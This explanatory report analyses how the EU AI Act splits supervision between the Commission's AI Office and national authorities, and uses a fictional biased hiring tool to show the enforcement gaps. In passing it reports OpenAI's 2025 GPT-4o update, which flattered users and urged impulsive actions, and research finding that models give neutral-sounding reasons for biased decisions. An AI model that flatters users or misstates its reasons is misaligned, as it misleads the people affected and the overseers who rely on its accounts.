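# Enforcement gaps when AI models and AI applications are supervised by different authorities

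## Two levels of AI supervision in the European Union

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. In July 2026 the EU's legislators changed its timetable and division of powers through an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), or the AI Omnibus.

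Two sets of authorities enforce the EU's AI Act. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises general-purpose AI models through its AI Office. These models can do many different tasks, and include OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini. In the 27 member states, national authorities supervise most of the products and services that companies build with those models. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing for the European Parliament, describes this as hybrid enforcement and reports researchers' concern that the national part, which is still dominant, could make enforcement uneven.

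The arrangement is simple when a problem falls under a single authority. When one company's model fails inside another company's product and harms people in one country, it is harder to determine who is responsible for the failure and which authority they answer to.

### Models and systems

The division of labour depends on the difference between a model and an AI system. *Article 3* of the Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows significant generality, can competently do a wide range of tasks and can be built into many different products. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. According to *Recital 97*, in the Act's preamble, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. ChatGPT, for example, is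 a system that uses a GPT model to produce its answers.

A company can put a model on the market as a download or through an application programming interface (API). With an API, the customer's software sends requests over the internet to a model that usually runs on computers the maker controls. The customer never holds a copy, and the maker can change the model at its own end.

The line between model and system is less clear than these definitions suggest. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed academic literature and regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found 83 definitions of an AI system or a related term but only 43 of an AI model. The Act has the same imbalance, since Article 3 defines general-purpose models but not AI models as such. For today's neural networks, Sun and colleagues propose defining a model as its trained parameters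 (the numbers that training adjusts) and its architecture (the structure in which those numbers sit). They define a system as the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs.

Whether a fault lies in the model or in the application built on it can determine who is responsible. In a Chinese case over AlienChat, a chatbot application, the court convicted the application's developers of producing obscene material. According to Sun and colleagues, the court placed the fault with the system's developers rather than the underlying model because it found that system-level components had elicited the behaviour. In a hiring tool, one such component would be the written instructions given to the model for scoring a CV. The proposed definition would assign a fault in those instructions to the tool and a fault in the trained parameters to the model.

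### From the model company to the affected person

Several parties usually stand between a model and the people it affects. A *provider* develops a model or system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. A *downstream provider* builds a system on a model, whether its own or another firm's. A *deployer* is an organisation that uses the system in its work, such as an employer or a hospital. The affected person, such as a job applicant, comes last and may have no contract with the companies further up the chain. Article 3 does not define "affected person".

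According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model provider must keep technical documentation for the AI Office and inform the companies that build on its model. For high-risk systems, which are those used for purposes the Act treats as sensitive, such as hiring or credit, Article 25(4) as amended in 2026 also requires a written agreement between the system's provider and the supplier of its model. The agreement must cover the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The amendment also made breaches of this duty punishable by a fine. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt from the written agreement, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

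A company that develops a model, builds it into its own product and sells that product has the duties of both a model provider and a system provider.

### Two kinds of authority

At national level, the Act relies on market surveillance authorities, the type of body that already checks whether goods on sale meet EU product rules. They can examine a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, require corrective measures and impose penalties. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* explains that anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement may complain to these authorities.

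Only the Commission may enforce the rules on general-purpose models. According to *Recital 162* of the AI Act, legislators did this to make the best use of expertise at Union level. The Commission can demand information, seek access to a model to evaluate it, require measures against risks, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, a European Commission note, the AI Office calls "technical compliance dialogues" with companies its first tool of choice and says it keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

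The AI Office also supervises certain systems, mainly those whose developer also made the underlying model. When one company builds a product on another company's model, national authorities normally supervise the product, while the AI Office supervises the model.

### What applies, and from when

The two levels started at different times. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and the text of the Omnibus.

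| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Prohibitions of certain AI practices; duties on staff knowledge of AI ("AI literacy") |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement of the rules on models, prohibited practices, transparency and AI literacy |
| 2 December 2026 | Prohibition of systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, subject to conditions |
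| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for stand-alone uses, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

Under the 2024 text, the rules for stand-alone high-risk uses would have begun on 2 August 2026, the day the Commission gained its enforcement powers over models. The Omnibus delayed the high-risk rules by 16 months. In its preamble, the European Union said the main reasons were that technical standards were late and that member states were late in setting up their authorities.

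For those 16 months, the Commission can enforce the duties of model companies, but national authorities cannot enforce most duties of the companies that turn models into high-risk products. For AI inside regulated products, the gap lasts two years. In the meantime, national authorities can, at least on paper, act against prohibited practices and enforce the transparency rules, which include the marking and labelling of AI-generated content. But a CV-screening tool that ranks women lower would probably break neither set of rules.

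The earlier start of the rules for models does little to fill that gap. A model provider's duties mainly concern documentation, information for downstream companies and, for the most capable models, systemic risks, which are large-scale risks that can spread from the model through the products built on it. None of these duties requires the provider to make sure that a particular hiring tool treats men and women alike.

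Discrimination law still applies, and other bodies enforce it. Under the amended Article 77, an equality body can obtain documents that companies keep under the AI Act through the market surveillance authority. But the duty to draw up a technical file for a high-risk system is among the postponed rules, so there may be little for the equality body to request until December 2027.

The postponement also has effects beyond the new start date. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system lawfully on the market before the start date stays outside the Act's high-risk regime unless its design changes significantly after that date. If one unit was sold before then, the exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, but private employers' tools have no such deadline. It is unclear how the design-change rule applies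 to a tool that reaches its model through an API. The Omnibus does not explicitly address whether an update by the model company counts as a significant change in the tool's design if the tool's own code stays the same.

### A fictional hiring case, and four ways it could fail

Suppose that in early 2028 a Portuguese firm starts to sell a tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs. To read the CVs, the tool uses a language model built by a US company, which the firm pays for online access. Employers in Portugal and Spain buy the tool and use the rankings to decide whom to interview. After the US company updates the model, the tool starts to rank women lower than men with comparable CVs.

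The US company is the model provider, the Portuguese firm is the downstream provider, and the employers are deployers. The Act applies to all of them. Article 2 covers providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended text). The European Commission's *Employment* guidance classes CV-ranking tools like this one as high-risk and gives the low ranking of candidates of one gender as an example of what can go wrong. Because the firm first sold its tool after 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules apply to it from the start.

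Even so, the women may get no help from the Act's supervisors, and there are four different ways in which that could happen.

A *competence gap* exists when no authority has the legal power to act against the conduct that caused the harm. If the Portuguese firm had launched the same tool in November 2027 and not changed its design, no authority could enforce the high-risk rules against the firm in 2028.

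An *information gap* exists when an authority has the power to act but cannot get the evidence it needs. The Portuguese authority can demand the firm's own files, but the US company holds the record of what changed in the update. A national authority may ask the AI Office to request a model's documentation on its behalf, so the gap exists only if this request fails or the documentation does not show the cause.

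With a *remedy gap*, the authority can act and can prove its case, but its orders do not reach the cause. It might order the Portuguese firm to withdraw the tool while the US company keeps supplying the same model to other makers of hiring software. A similar problem has already arisen in data protection. Sun and colleagues cite Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, when the regulator restricted the service even though the disputed personal data might already have been embedded in the model.

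A *time gap* occurs when the right authority has the evidence and can issue an order that would work, but acts too late to prevent or undo the harm, for instance after the employers have filled their vacancies.

The distinctions matter because each kind of gap needs a different remedy. More staff might shorten a time gap, but would not help an authority that has no power to act. A new power to demand documents would not help an authority if the only company it can give orders to cannot change the model.

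An overlap, where two authorities may both act on the same facts, is different from all four gaps. There would be an overlap if the Portuguese and Spanish authorities each opened a file on the hiring tool. An overlap can waste effort, produce contradictory findings or expose a company to two penalties for one fault, but at least one authority is able to deal with the problem. The Act's original Recital 161, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives avoiding overlapping competences as the reason for moving some systems to the AI Office. An overlap can still turn into a time gap if each authority waits for the other to go first.

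The high-risk rules do not apply yet, so the best available evidence on how such a case would go comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Since 2018, it has required national authorities to handle cross-border cases together, with one of them in the lead. Authorities that receive complaints under the GDPR have also had to depend on another authority to act. However, as Marcelin notes, GDPR enforcement is in principle decentralised, whereas the AI Act places models under the Commission alone.

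## Which authority is responsible for which AI system

Article 88(1) of the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power over general-purpose models (*Article 88*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). Article 88(2) allows a national authority to ask the Commission to use that power (ai-act-law.eu).

The amended Article 75(1), reproduced in full on the European Commission's *Article 75* page, makes the AI Office "exclusively competent" for some AI systems, so no national authority may enforce the Act against the providers of those systems. The AI Office's exclusive competence covers same-provider systems, where one provider, or several providers in the same undertaking (roughly, the same corporate group), developed both the general-purpose model and the system built on it. It also covers any AI system that is, or forms part of, a very large online platform or search engine. The Commission designates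 these services under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, once they reach 45 million monthly users in the EU.

National authorities supervise nearly everything else. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

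The type of model also affects which authority is responsible. A diagram in the European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a presentation to member states' delegates, shows national authorities supervising systems built on "narrow" models. If a model company built a hiring tool on a small model that could only score CVs, a national authority would normally supervise that tool, even though the AI Office supervises the company's chatbot.

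### The four exceptions

Some same-provider systems stay with national authorities. Article 75(1)(a) lists four exceptions:

- systems related to products under the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices
- systems in point 2 of Annex III, which covers safety components of critical infrastructure such as electricity and water supply
- systems provided by law enforcement authorities, border authorities and financial institutions, "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)"
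- systems for the administration of justice, which fall under point 8 of Annex III

The reason given in the Omnibus's preamble (recital 31, on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database) is that some fields already have specialised supervisors and responsibility should stay with them.

The exception for police, border authorities and banks is ambiguously worded. Its condition refers to Article 74(6), which concerns only financial institutions, according to the European Commission's *Article 74* page. The rule on police and border systems is in Article 74(8). If the condition applies to the whole list, no police system can meet it. The more sensible reading is that it applies only to financial institutions, since legislators would otherwise have had no reason to list the police, but the wording allows both readings.

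Even on that reading, the exception is narrow, because it covers systems provided by the police, and few police forces are likely to develop both a general-purpose model and a system that runs on it. If a model company sells its own analysis tool to the police, the exception does not apply. The AI Office would supervise the company, and a national authority would supervise the police force that uses the tool.

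None of the exceptions applies to systems inside very large platforms. Read literally, Article 75(1) would put a bank's credit tool under the AI Office if the bank offered it inside a very large shopping platform, but under a financial supervisor if the bank offered it on its own website.

### What changed from the 2024 text

The original Article 75 gave the AI Office "powers to monitor and supervise" AI systems built on a model from the same provider, but it did not make those powers exclusive. It did not mention corporate groups or platforms. The law firm Mishcon de Reya still has a copy online, titled *Article 75 Mutual Assistance, Market Surveillance and Control of General-Purpose AI Systems*.

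The original recital 161 left national authorities responsible "in all other cases", which suggests that legislators meant the AI Office to act alone even before the Omnibus. But a recital only helps to interpret a law. Until the Omnibus changed it, Article 75 itself did not stop a national authority from opening its own case against a model company's chatbot.

The AI Office now supervises the provider of any AI system inside a very large platform, even if the provider uses another company's model or the system uses no general-purpose model. The algorithm that ranks posts in a news feed is therefore covered if it meets the Act's definition of an AI system.

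If a very large professional network built the Portuguese firm's hiring tool into its job pages, the AI Office would become responsible for the firm. If the firm also sold the tool directly to employers, national authorities would have a claim to supervise those sales. Article 75 does not define "integrated into" and has no rule for a product sold in both ways.

### Nine cases

The table below applies Articles 74, 75 and 88 to systems that use a general-purpose model, assuming the high-risk rules have started to apply. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download.

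| Case | Model provider | System provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model company's own chatbot, used by an unrelated employer | AI Office | AI Office | National authority |
| The Portuguese hiring tool, built on the US company's model | AI Office | National authority | National authority |
| A chatbot that a very large platform develops and runs itself | AI Office | AI Office | AI Office |
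| A chatbot that an outside firm supplies to a very large platform | AI Office | AI Office | National authority |
| A bank's own credit tool, built on another company's model | AI Office | National financial supervisor | National financial supervisor |
| A medical device, even if its maker also made the model | AI Office | National authority for medical devices | National authority for medical devices |
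| A police force's own system, built on another company's model | AI Office | Data protection authority or similar independent body | Data protection authority or similar independent body |
| A firm's product, built on an open-weight model that the firm has lightly fine-tuned | AI Office, for the original maker | National authority | National authority |
| The same product after very extensive fine-tuning | AI Office, for the original maker and for the firm's changes | Probably the AI Office | National authority, unless the firm uses the product itself |

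Member states have some choice over which national authority supervises an AI system. Article 74 allows them to choose an authority other than the specialised one for regulated products or banks, provided that it coordinates with the specialised one. For AI systems used in policing, border control and justice, they must choose a data protection authority or a body that meets equivalent conditions.

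Exclusive competence covers a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same undertaking as the provider. Other deployers remain under national supervision (Recital 31).

Suppose the US company stopped supplying the Portuguese firm and sold its own hiring tool to the same employers. The AI Office would then supervise the company as both model provider and system provider, while national authorities in Portugal and Spain would still supervise the employers. If the tool ranked a woman low, the cause might be the tool or an employer who ignored the instructions for use. The AI Office could investigate the company and a national authority could investigate the employer, but neither could act against both. The amendment therefore puts a model and a system from the same company under one authority, but leaves employers' use of the system under another.

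Because of the same division, which authority supervises a platform company under the AI Act depends on who provides its chatbot. If an outside firm supplies the chatbot, the platform company is an unrelated deployer, and a national authority supervises its use of the chatbot, even though the Commission supervises the same platform under the DSA. If the platform company offers the chatbot under its own name, it may count as the provider, in which case the AI Office supervises it instead.

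Under Article 25(1) of the Act, an employer can also become the provider of a high-risk system if it gives a general-purpose chatbot a new high-risk purpose, such as ranking job applicants. Because it did not make the model, a national authority would supervise the employer as both provider and deployer. The AI Office would still supervise the chatbot's maker.

Article 75(2) covers some of these situations. National authorities must work with the AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose system if deployers can use it directly for a high-risk purpose and the authorities suspect it breaks the rules. Legislators did not rewrite that paragraph when they gave the AI Office exclusive competence. For a model company's own chatbot, the national authority can presumably now only assist the AI Office.

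### Companies in the same group

Under the 2024 wording, an AI company could have put its model in one subsidiary and its chatbot in another, then argued that the two had different providers. The reference to providers in the same undertaking blocks that argument.

The Omnibus adds several definitions to Article 3 of the Act, but none for "undertaking". In EU competition law, the word means an economic unit that can contain several companies. A company usually belongs to the same undertaking as a parent that controls it, but not to the same undertaking as a minority investor without decisive influence. Courts may well apply the same test here, although the Omnibus does not require it.

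Under that test, the supervisor of the Portuguese hiring tool would depend on who owned the Portuguese firm. If the US company bought the whole firm, the tool would become a same-provider system and the AI Office would supervise it, even if the tool itself had not changed. If the US company bought 30% of the shares, the supervisor would depend on whether the company also controlled the firm's decisions, for example through veto rights. A national authority would have to read shareholder agreements to be sure whether it had jurisdiction.

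A sale could also happen during an investigation. Article 75 has no rule for a national case already open when supervision of the product moves to the AI Office. The national authority could hand over its file, but it is unclear whether the AI Office could rely on the national findings or would need to start again.

### Firms that modify a model

Many companies fine-tune a model, which means they train it further on their own data. This raises the question of whether they have made a new model and taken on a model provider's duties. The European Commission answered this question on 18 July 2025 in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

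A firm that modifies a model becomes a model provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge, a law firm's blog. The guidelines use training compute, the number of calculations that training requires, as a working measure. According to the European Commission, the firm becomes a provider if its modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. Its duties then cover only the modification, so it must document its changes and new training data rather than the whole model.

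Few firms will come near that threshold. For a given model, training compute grows roughly in proportion to the amount of text. If a company trained a model on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), another firm would have to train it on over 5 trillion additional tokens to exceed the threshold. A firm that adapts the model for hiring might use 10 million, which is 500,000 times fewer. The Commission set the threshold high so that most developers could build on existing models without taking on a model provider's duties.

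Compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a change is. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) point out in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that firms that modify models can improve their capabilities or damage their safety features, which can make rules for the original developers ineffective. They consider placing duties directly on the modifying firms as one possible answer. Technology's Legal Edge makes the related criticism of the guidelines that a small amount of fine-tuning can materially change an open-weight model's capabilities and still stay below the threshold.

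The one-third test applies only to firms that modify someone else's model (see the law firm comparison in Orrick's *EU Commission*, 2025). The US company remains the provider of the model behind the Portuguese tool, however much it updates that model.

The Omnibus has probably made crossing the threshold more consequential. A firm that crosses it is the provider of the modified model. If the firm also builds a product on that model, the same provider has developed both, and Article 75(1)(a) would move supervision of the product from a national authority to the AI Office. This would have the odd result that a firm could change the supervisor of an entire high-risk product by running a longer training job. The guidelines do not settle whether supervision would move, because they predate the Omnibus and concern only the duties of model providers. They are also not legally binding, and the Court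 of Justice of the European Union has the final say on what the Act means.

### Agents

An AI agent is software that takes in information and acts on it, for instance by sending messages or operating other programs. The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and is itself an AI system, because it usually has an interface. *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, took a similar position in April 2026.

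If the maker of a model also builds an agent on it, the agent is normally a same-provider system, which the AI Office supervises. If another company builds an agent on the same model, a national authority supervises the agent. That agent is still relevant to the AI Office, because the Commission can consider a model's autonomy and use of tools when deciding whether the model poses systemic risk.

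It is harder to determine which authority is responsible for an agent that uses several models. A company might build an agent that uses its own model for conversation and a competitor's for writing code. Article 75(1)(a) refers to "the model and the system", as if each system had one model. The article could cover the whole agent because one of the models is the company's own, or exclude the agent because the other is not. The company could also switch between models from one request to the next.

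Agents can also connect systems that have different supervisors. For example, a Spanish recruiter might tell a model company's agent to find candidates. The agent opens the Portuguese hiring tool, reads its ranking and sends out invitations. The AI Office supervises the agent's maker, a national authority supervises the Portuguese firm, and the Spanish authority supervises the recruiter. Each authority has a clear role, but a fault in how the agent read the ranking would concern all three. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary.

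### The argument over centralisation

The Commission proposed exclusive competence in November 2025 as part of a package to simplify the AI Act. The proposal (available on IPEX) listed centralising oversight among the simplifying measures. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) described the package as a further centralisation of enforcement.

The main argument for the change was coherence, since the Commission already supervised the models and, under the DSA, the largest platforms. Recitals 31 and 32 add that these systems have a wide reach and can cause large harms. Another argument was that central supervision would need fewer staff. In its December 2025 presentation, the Commission estimated that the AI Office would need 53 full-time staff for the new task, 15 of them redeployed from other work, while member states would need a total of 117 if they kept it. One office could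 plausibly need fewer people than 27 countries, but both estimates came from the Commission, which wanted the new power.

In the same presentation, the Commission answered questions about the AI Office's independence, resources and coordination with other authorities, which suggests that these points worried national delegates. Independence was the most serious point because the AI Office is part of the Commission, which also runs the EU's industrial and trade policy. The Commission replied that the office would have the powers of a market surveillance authority without being one, so the independence requirements for national authorities did not apply to it. It likewise read the special conditions for supervisors of AI systems used in policing and justice as rules for member states when they appoint authorities.

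That reply explains why the law did not require the AI Office to be independent, but it gives little reason to think the office would be independent in practice. The adopted exceptions for police, border and justice systems partly ease the problem, although the police exception may cover very little.

In January 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national data protection authorities sit, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) gave a joint opinion on the proposed Digital Omnibus on AI. They warned that national authorities might be unable to act when the AI Office had not acted or did not intend to, according to a law firm's summary, Abreu Advogados' *Opinion on the proposed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. In a press release, the EDPB and EDPS (2026) asked legislators to define the AI Office's role clearly in the binding articles of the law. They also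 wanted to preserve the EDPS's role for AI that EU institutions use, according to eucrim's *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards*.

The division of competences was still unsettled in April 2026, when a Council of the EU (2026) negotiating paper listed it among five political topics for a meeting with the Parliament on 28 April. It does not seem to have been the main obstacle to a deal, since Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* attributes the delay to disagreement over the regulated products in Annex I. The Parliament approved the final text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, according to the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

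Legislators accepted part of what the data protection bodies had asked for. New Articles 75a to 75d set out the AI Office's powers and their limits in the law itself, whereas the Commission had planned to specify them later in an implementing act, which it adopts on its own. Only recital 31 states that the AI Office's exclusive competence does not extend to AI used by EU institutions, although Article 74(9) separately makes the EDPS the supervisor of those institutions.

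The data protection bodies got less of what they wanted on their main concern. A national authority may ask the AI Office to take up a case, and the AI Office must reply. If the AI Office refuses, the national authority cannot itself take the case against the provider. The AI Office does have the power to act, so this is not strictly a competence gap, but that distinction may not matter much to someone harmed by the system.

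### Fewer overlaps, but few gaps closed

Under the 2024 text, almost every AI system already had a responsible authority on paper, because national authorities were responsible for the systems that the AI Office did not supervise. The Omnibus therefore had few gaps in competence to close and mainly removed overlap. It also gave the AI Office an explicit power to fine the providers of the systems it supervises, which the old Article 75 did not mention.

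Exclusive competence also makes mistakes about which authority is responsible more serious. Under the 2024 text, a national authority that misjudged whether a chatbot was a same-provider system could argue that it had the power to act anyway. Now a company can challenge a decision by either a national authority or the AI Office on the ground that the case belonged to the other. The disputes could depend on a shareholder agreement, the amount of compute in a training run or the meaning of "integrated". Article 75 contains general duties to cooperate and consult, but no procedure for deciding which authority is competent. Such a dispute would more likely delay enforcement than leave a system without a competent authority, because one of the two would be competent in the end.

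Apart from the exemption for older high-risk systems, the clearest remaining competence gap concerns modified models. Suppose someone removes an open-weight model's safety training with a small amount of fine-tuning and publishes the new parameters for free. Under the Commission's guidelines, that person is probably not a model provider, because the fine-tuning used far less compute than the threshold. They are not a system provider either, because they published a model without an interface or other components.

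If a company builds a product on the modified model, a national authority can act against that company. If people download the model and run it at home, there may be no system provider, and the Act does not treat people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes as deployers. The AI Office could examine whether the original maker had dealt with this risk, but only if the original model was one with systemic risk. To act against the person who modified the model, the Commission would have to depart from its own compute threshold and find that a small modification had changed the model significantly.

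## How a model's fault reaches an application, and why its cause is hard to prove

Even when it is clear which authority supervises which company, someone still has to work out whose product went wrong. In the Portuguese hiring case, a rejected applicant sees only the rejection, and the employer sees a ranked list. The Portuguese firm sees the scores the model returned. The US company knows what it changed in the model, but may never see how a customer's tool turned its output into a ranking.

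### From the model to the rejection

A simple CV-ranking tool combines an applicant's CV, the job advertisement and the firm's instructions into one text and sends it to the model. The model returns a score. The tool's code then sorts the applicants and shows the employer a list. Many tools have more parts, and a fault can start, become hidden or get worse in any of them.

A firm could reverse the bias of its hiring product by changing only the model. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gave 13 language models the same instructions and 48,048 pairs of fictional male and female applicants with otherwise matching profiles. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, advanced men 1.92 percentage points more often than women. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.80 points, and GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, showed no measurable gap. Ten of the 12 newer models favoured women, so the fictional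 Portuguese tool would go against the recent pattern.

The downstream provider's instructions can bring out a bias that a simpler test misses. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) told models to screen CVs and warned them not to discriminate. The models showed little bias in a simple test. When the researchers kept the warnings but added realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, always in favour of Black and female candidates. Asking a model for its reasons is an unreliable remedy. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), which tested 18 models on anonymised CVs, this reduced bias in some models and increased it in others.

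Many tools also retrieve documents, such as a company's hiring policy, and pass them to the model. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) distinguishes four faults in a model's information, which can be missing, degraded, buried or polluted. An outdated hiring policy could make a sound model apply the wrong rule. Retrieval software, which may come from a third company, can also exclude people before their CVs reach the language model. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an audit of CV retrieval in which the software favoured White-associated names in 85% of comparisons.

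Fine-tuning can improve a model's performance on its main task and still add errors. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service agent that the delivery company Meituan built on Google's open-weight Gemma model and uses in seven countries and territories. The first round of training raised the share of simulated cases that the agent completed from 79% to 93%. The share with a confirmed error also rose, from 5.59% to 6.42%, a difference of only about five cases in a test of 559. A later experimental version had an error rate of 1.88%, but only because it handed conversations to human staff at once, and it completed 15.1% of cases. Anyone who checked only the error rate would have thought it was the better model.

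Connected tools are programs that the model can call, for example to look up a qualification. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, an order-tracking tool returned only "not picked up", and the agent told the customer that the food was still being prepared. The tool had given too little information, and the model had added a detail that the tool had not provided. The same could happen in a hiring application if its diploma database returned nothing for a Spanish degree and the model inferred that the applicant had no degree.

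An application can filter a model's input or its output. An input filter that deletes names from CVs can hide a bias without removing it. Karvonen and Marks found that models could infer an applicant's race from a college affiliation and became biased as a result. An auditor who tested such a tool by swapping male and female names would find nothing, because the filter deletes the names. An output filter can make a small fault worse. If the tool shows employers only applicants who score 70 or more, a fault that lowers a score from 70 to 69 removes that applicant from the list.

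The deployer could catch the error by reading the CVs, but may defer to the model instead. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* cites an experiment in which 528 participants screened CVs with a simulated biased AI and followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time. The model's explanations may not reveal the error either, since Karvonen and Marks found that models gave neutral-sounding reasons for biased decisions.

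### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a faulty model update in unusual detail. The company rolled out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear enough that OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT gives the model. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million active users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

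OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. Its automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good, although some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. If a model company made a similar unannounced change to a model that other firms use, those firms might first notice it as a fault in their own products.

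OpenAI's update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thought that together they might have made the model sycophantic. This was only an "early assessment", even though the company had the training records, both versions of the model and the usage data, none of which an outside authority would have at the start.

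OpenAI temporarily fixed the instructions to reduce the problem, although it traced the cause to training. Investigators therefore can't treat the disappearance of a harmful behaviour after a change of instructions as proof that the instructions caused it.

The episode shows how quickly one update can reach users in many countries, and that the faulty version can be gone within a week. It is not evidence that other companies' products changed. OpenAI's account covers only ChatGPT, and the software developer Simon Willison describes the model on his blog as a custom version of GPT-4o used by ChatGPT (Willison, 2025).

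### Why each authority may see only a few cases

When many applications use the same model, a defect can appear in all of them at once, but each national authority sees only the cases in its own country. Every authority may therefore miss a small increase in errors.

Suppose that hiring tools built on one model wrongly reject 5% of qualified women before an update and 5.5% afterwards, which is five more women in every 1,000. Suppose also that each of the 27 member states has one authority that can examine 2,000 job applications from after the update, and that everyone knows the old rate.

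| | One authority | All 27 together |
|---|---|---|
| Applications examined | 2,000 | 54,000 |
| Wrongful rejections expected at the old rate | 100 | 2,700 |
| Wrongful rejections at the new rate, on average | 110 | 2,970 |
| Normal chance variation (one standard deviation) | 9.7 | 50.6 |
| Excess, in standard deviations | 1.0 | 5.3 |

Ten extra rejections are well within normal variation for a single authority. If each authority raised an alarm at a level that chance alone would reach about one time in 20, about seven of the 27 would raise one and the other 20 would report no problem. About one would raise an alarm even if the model had no fault. In the pooled data, chance alone would produce an excess as large as the combined one less than one time in a million. Pooling helps because the excess grows 27-fold, while the chance variation grows only about five-fold, by the square root of 27.

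A real authority would have a harder task, because it would seldom know which rejections were wrongful and might begin with a handful of complaints rather than 2,000 records. Pooling is also much less effective if nobody records which model each tool used. If the faulty model had scored only a third of the 54,000 applicants, the excess would be 90 rejections, or 1.8 standard deviations, which is weak evidence. The authorities would need the model's name, its version and the date of each decision as well as the numbers.

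Products built on different models can also fail in the same way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

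Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with real CVs, in which every firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently at random, about 0.3% would get no interview anywhere. When the firms used different language models, around 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the figure does not measure wrongful rejection.

The same problem of interpretation arises in a larger hiring experiment. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested ten open models before and after post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave as they want. Each model chose between two applicants 121,600 times, across 76 occupations. The share of applicants whom the models consistently rejected rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% after it, partly because the models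 had become better at judging skills and qualifications and so agreed more often. But post-training also made them 3.6% less likely to choose older applicants, and the share consistently rejected ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that agreement between models is excessive only relative to some baseline. Two models may fail on the same questions just because those questions are hard. Similar complaints about several hiring tools would give an authority reason to look for a common cause, but would not prove that one exists.

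### Separating the causes

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that an investigator cannot tell from the records of a failed case whether something caused the failure or merely happened alongside it. To find the cause, the investigator has to change one thing, keep the rest the same and run the system again.

| Test | What it needs | Who normally holds it |
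|---|---|---|
| Replay the same CVs on the old and new model versions | The exact requests and settings; both versions | Tool's provider for the requests; model company for the versions |
| Put another model in the same tool | The tool's instructions, documents and code; access to the other model | Tool's provider; the other model's maker |
| Remove or change one component at a time | A working copy of the tool | Tool's provider |
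| Examine or edit the model's internals | The trained parameters, and ideally copies saved during training | Model company, or anyone if they are public |
| Compare the tool's ranking with the interviews offered | Hiring records | Employer |

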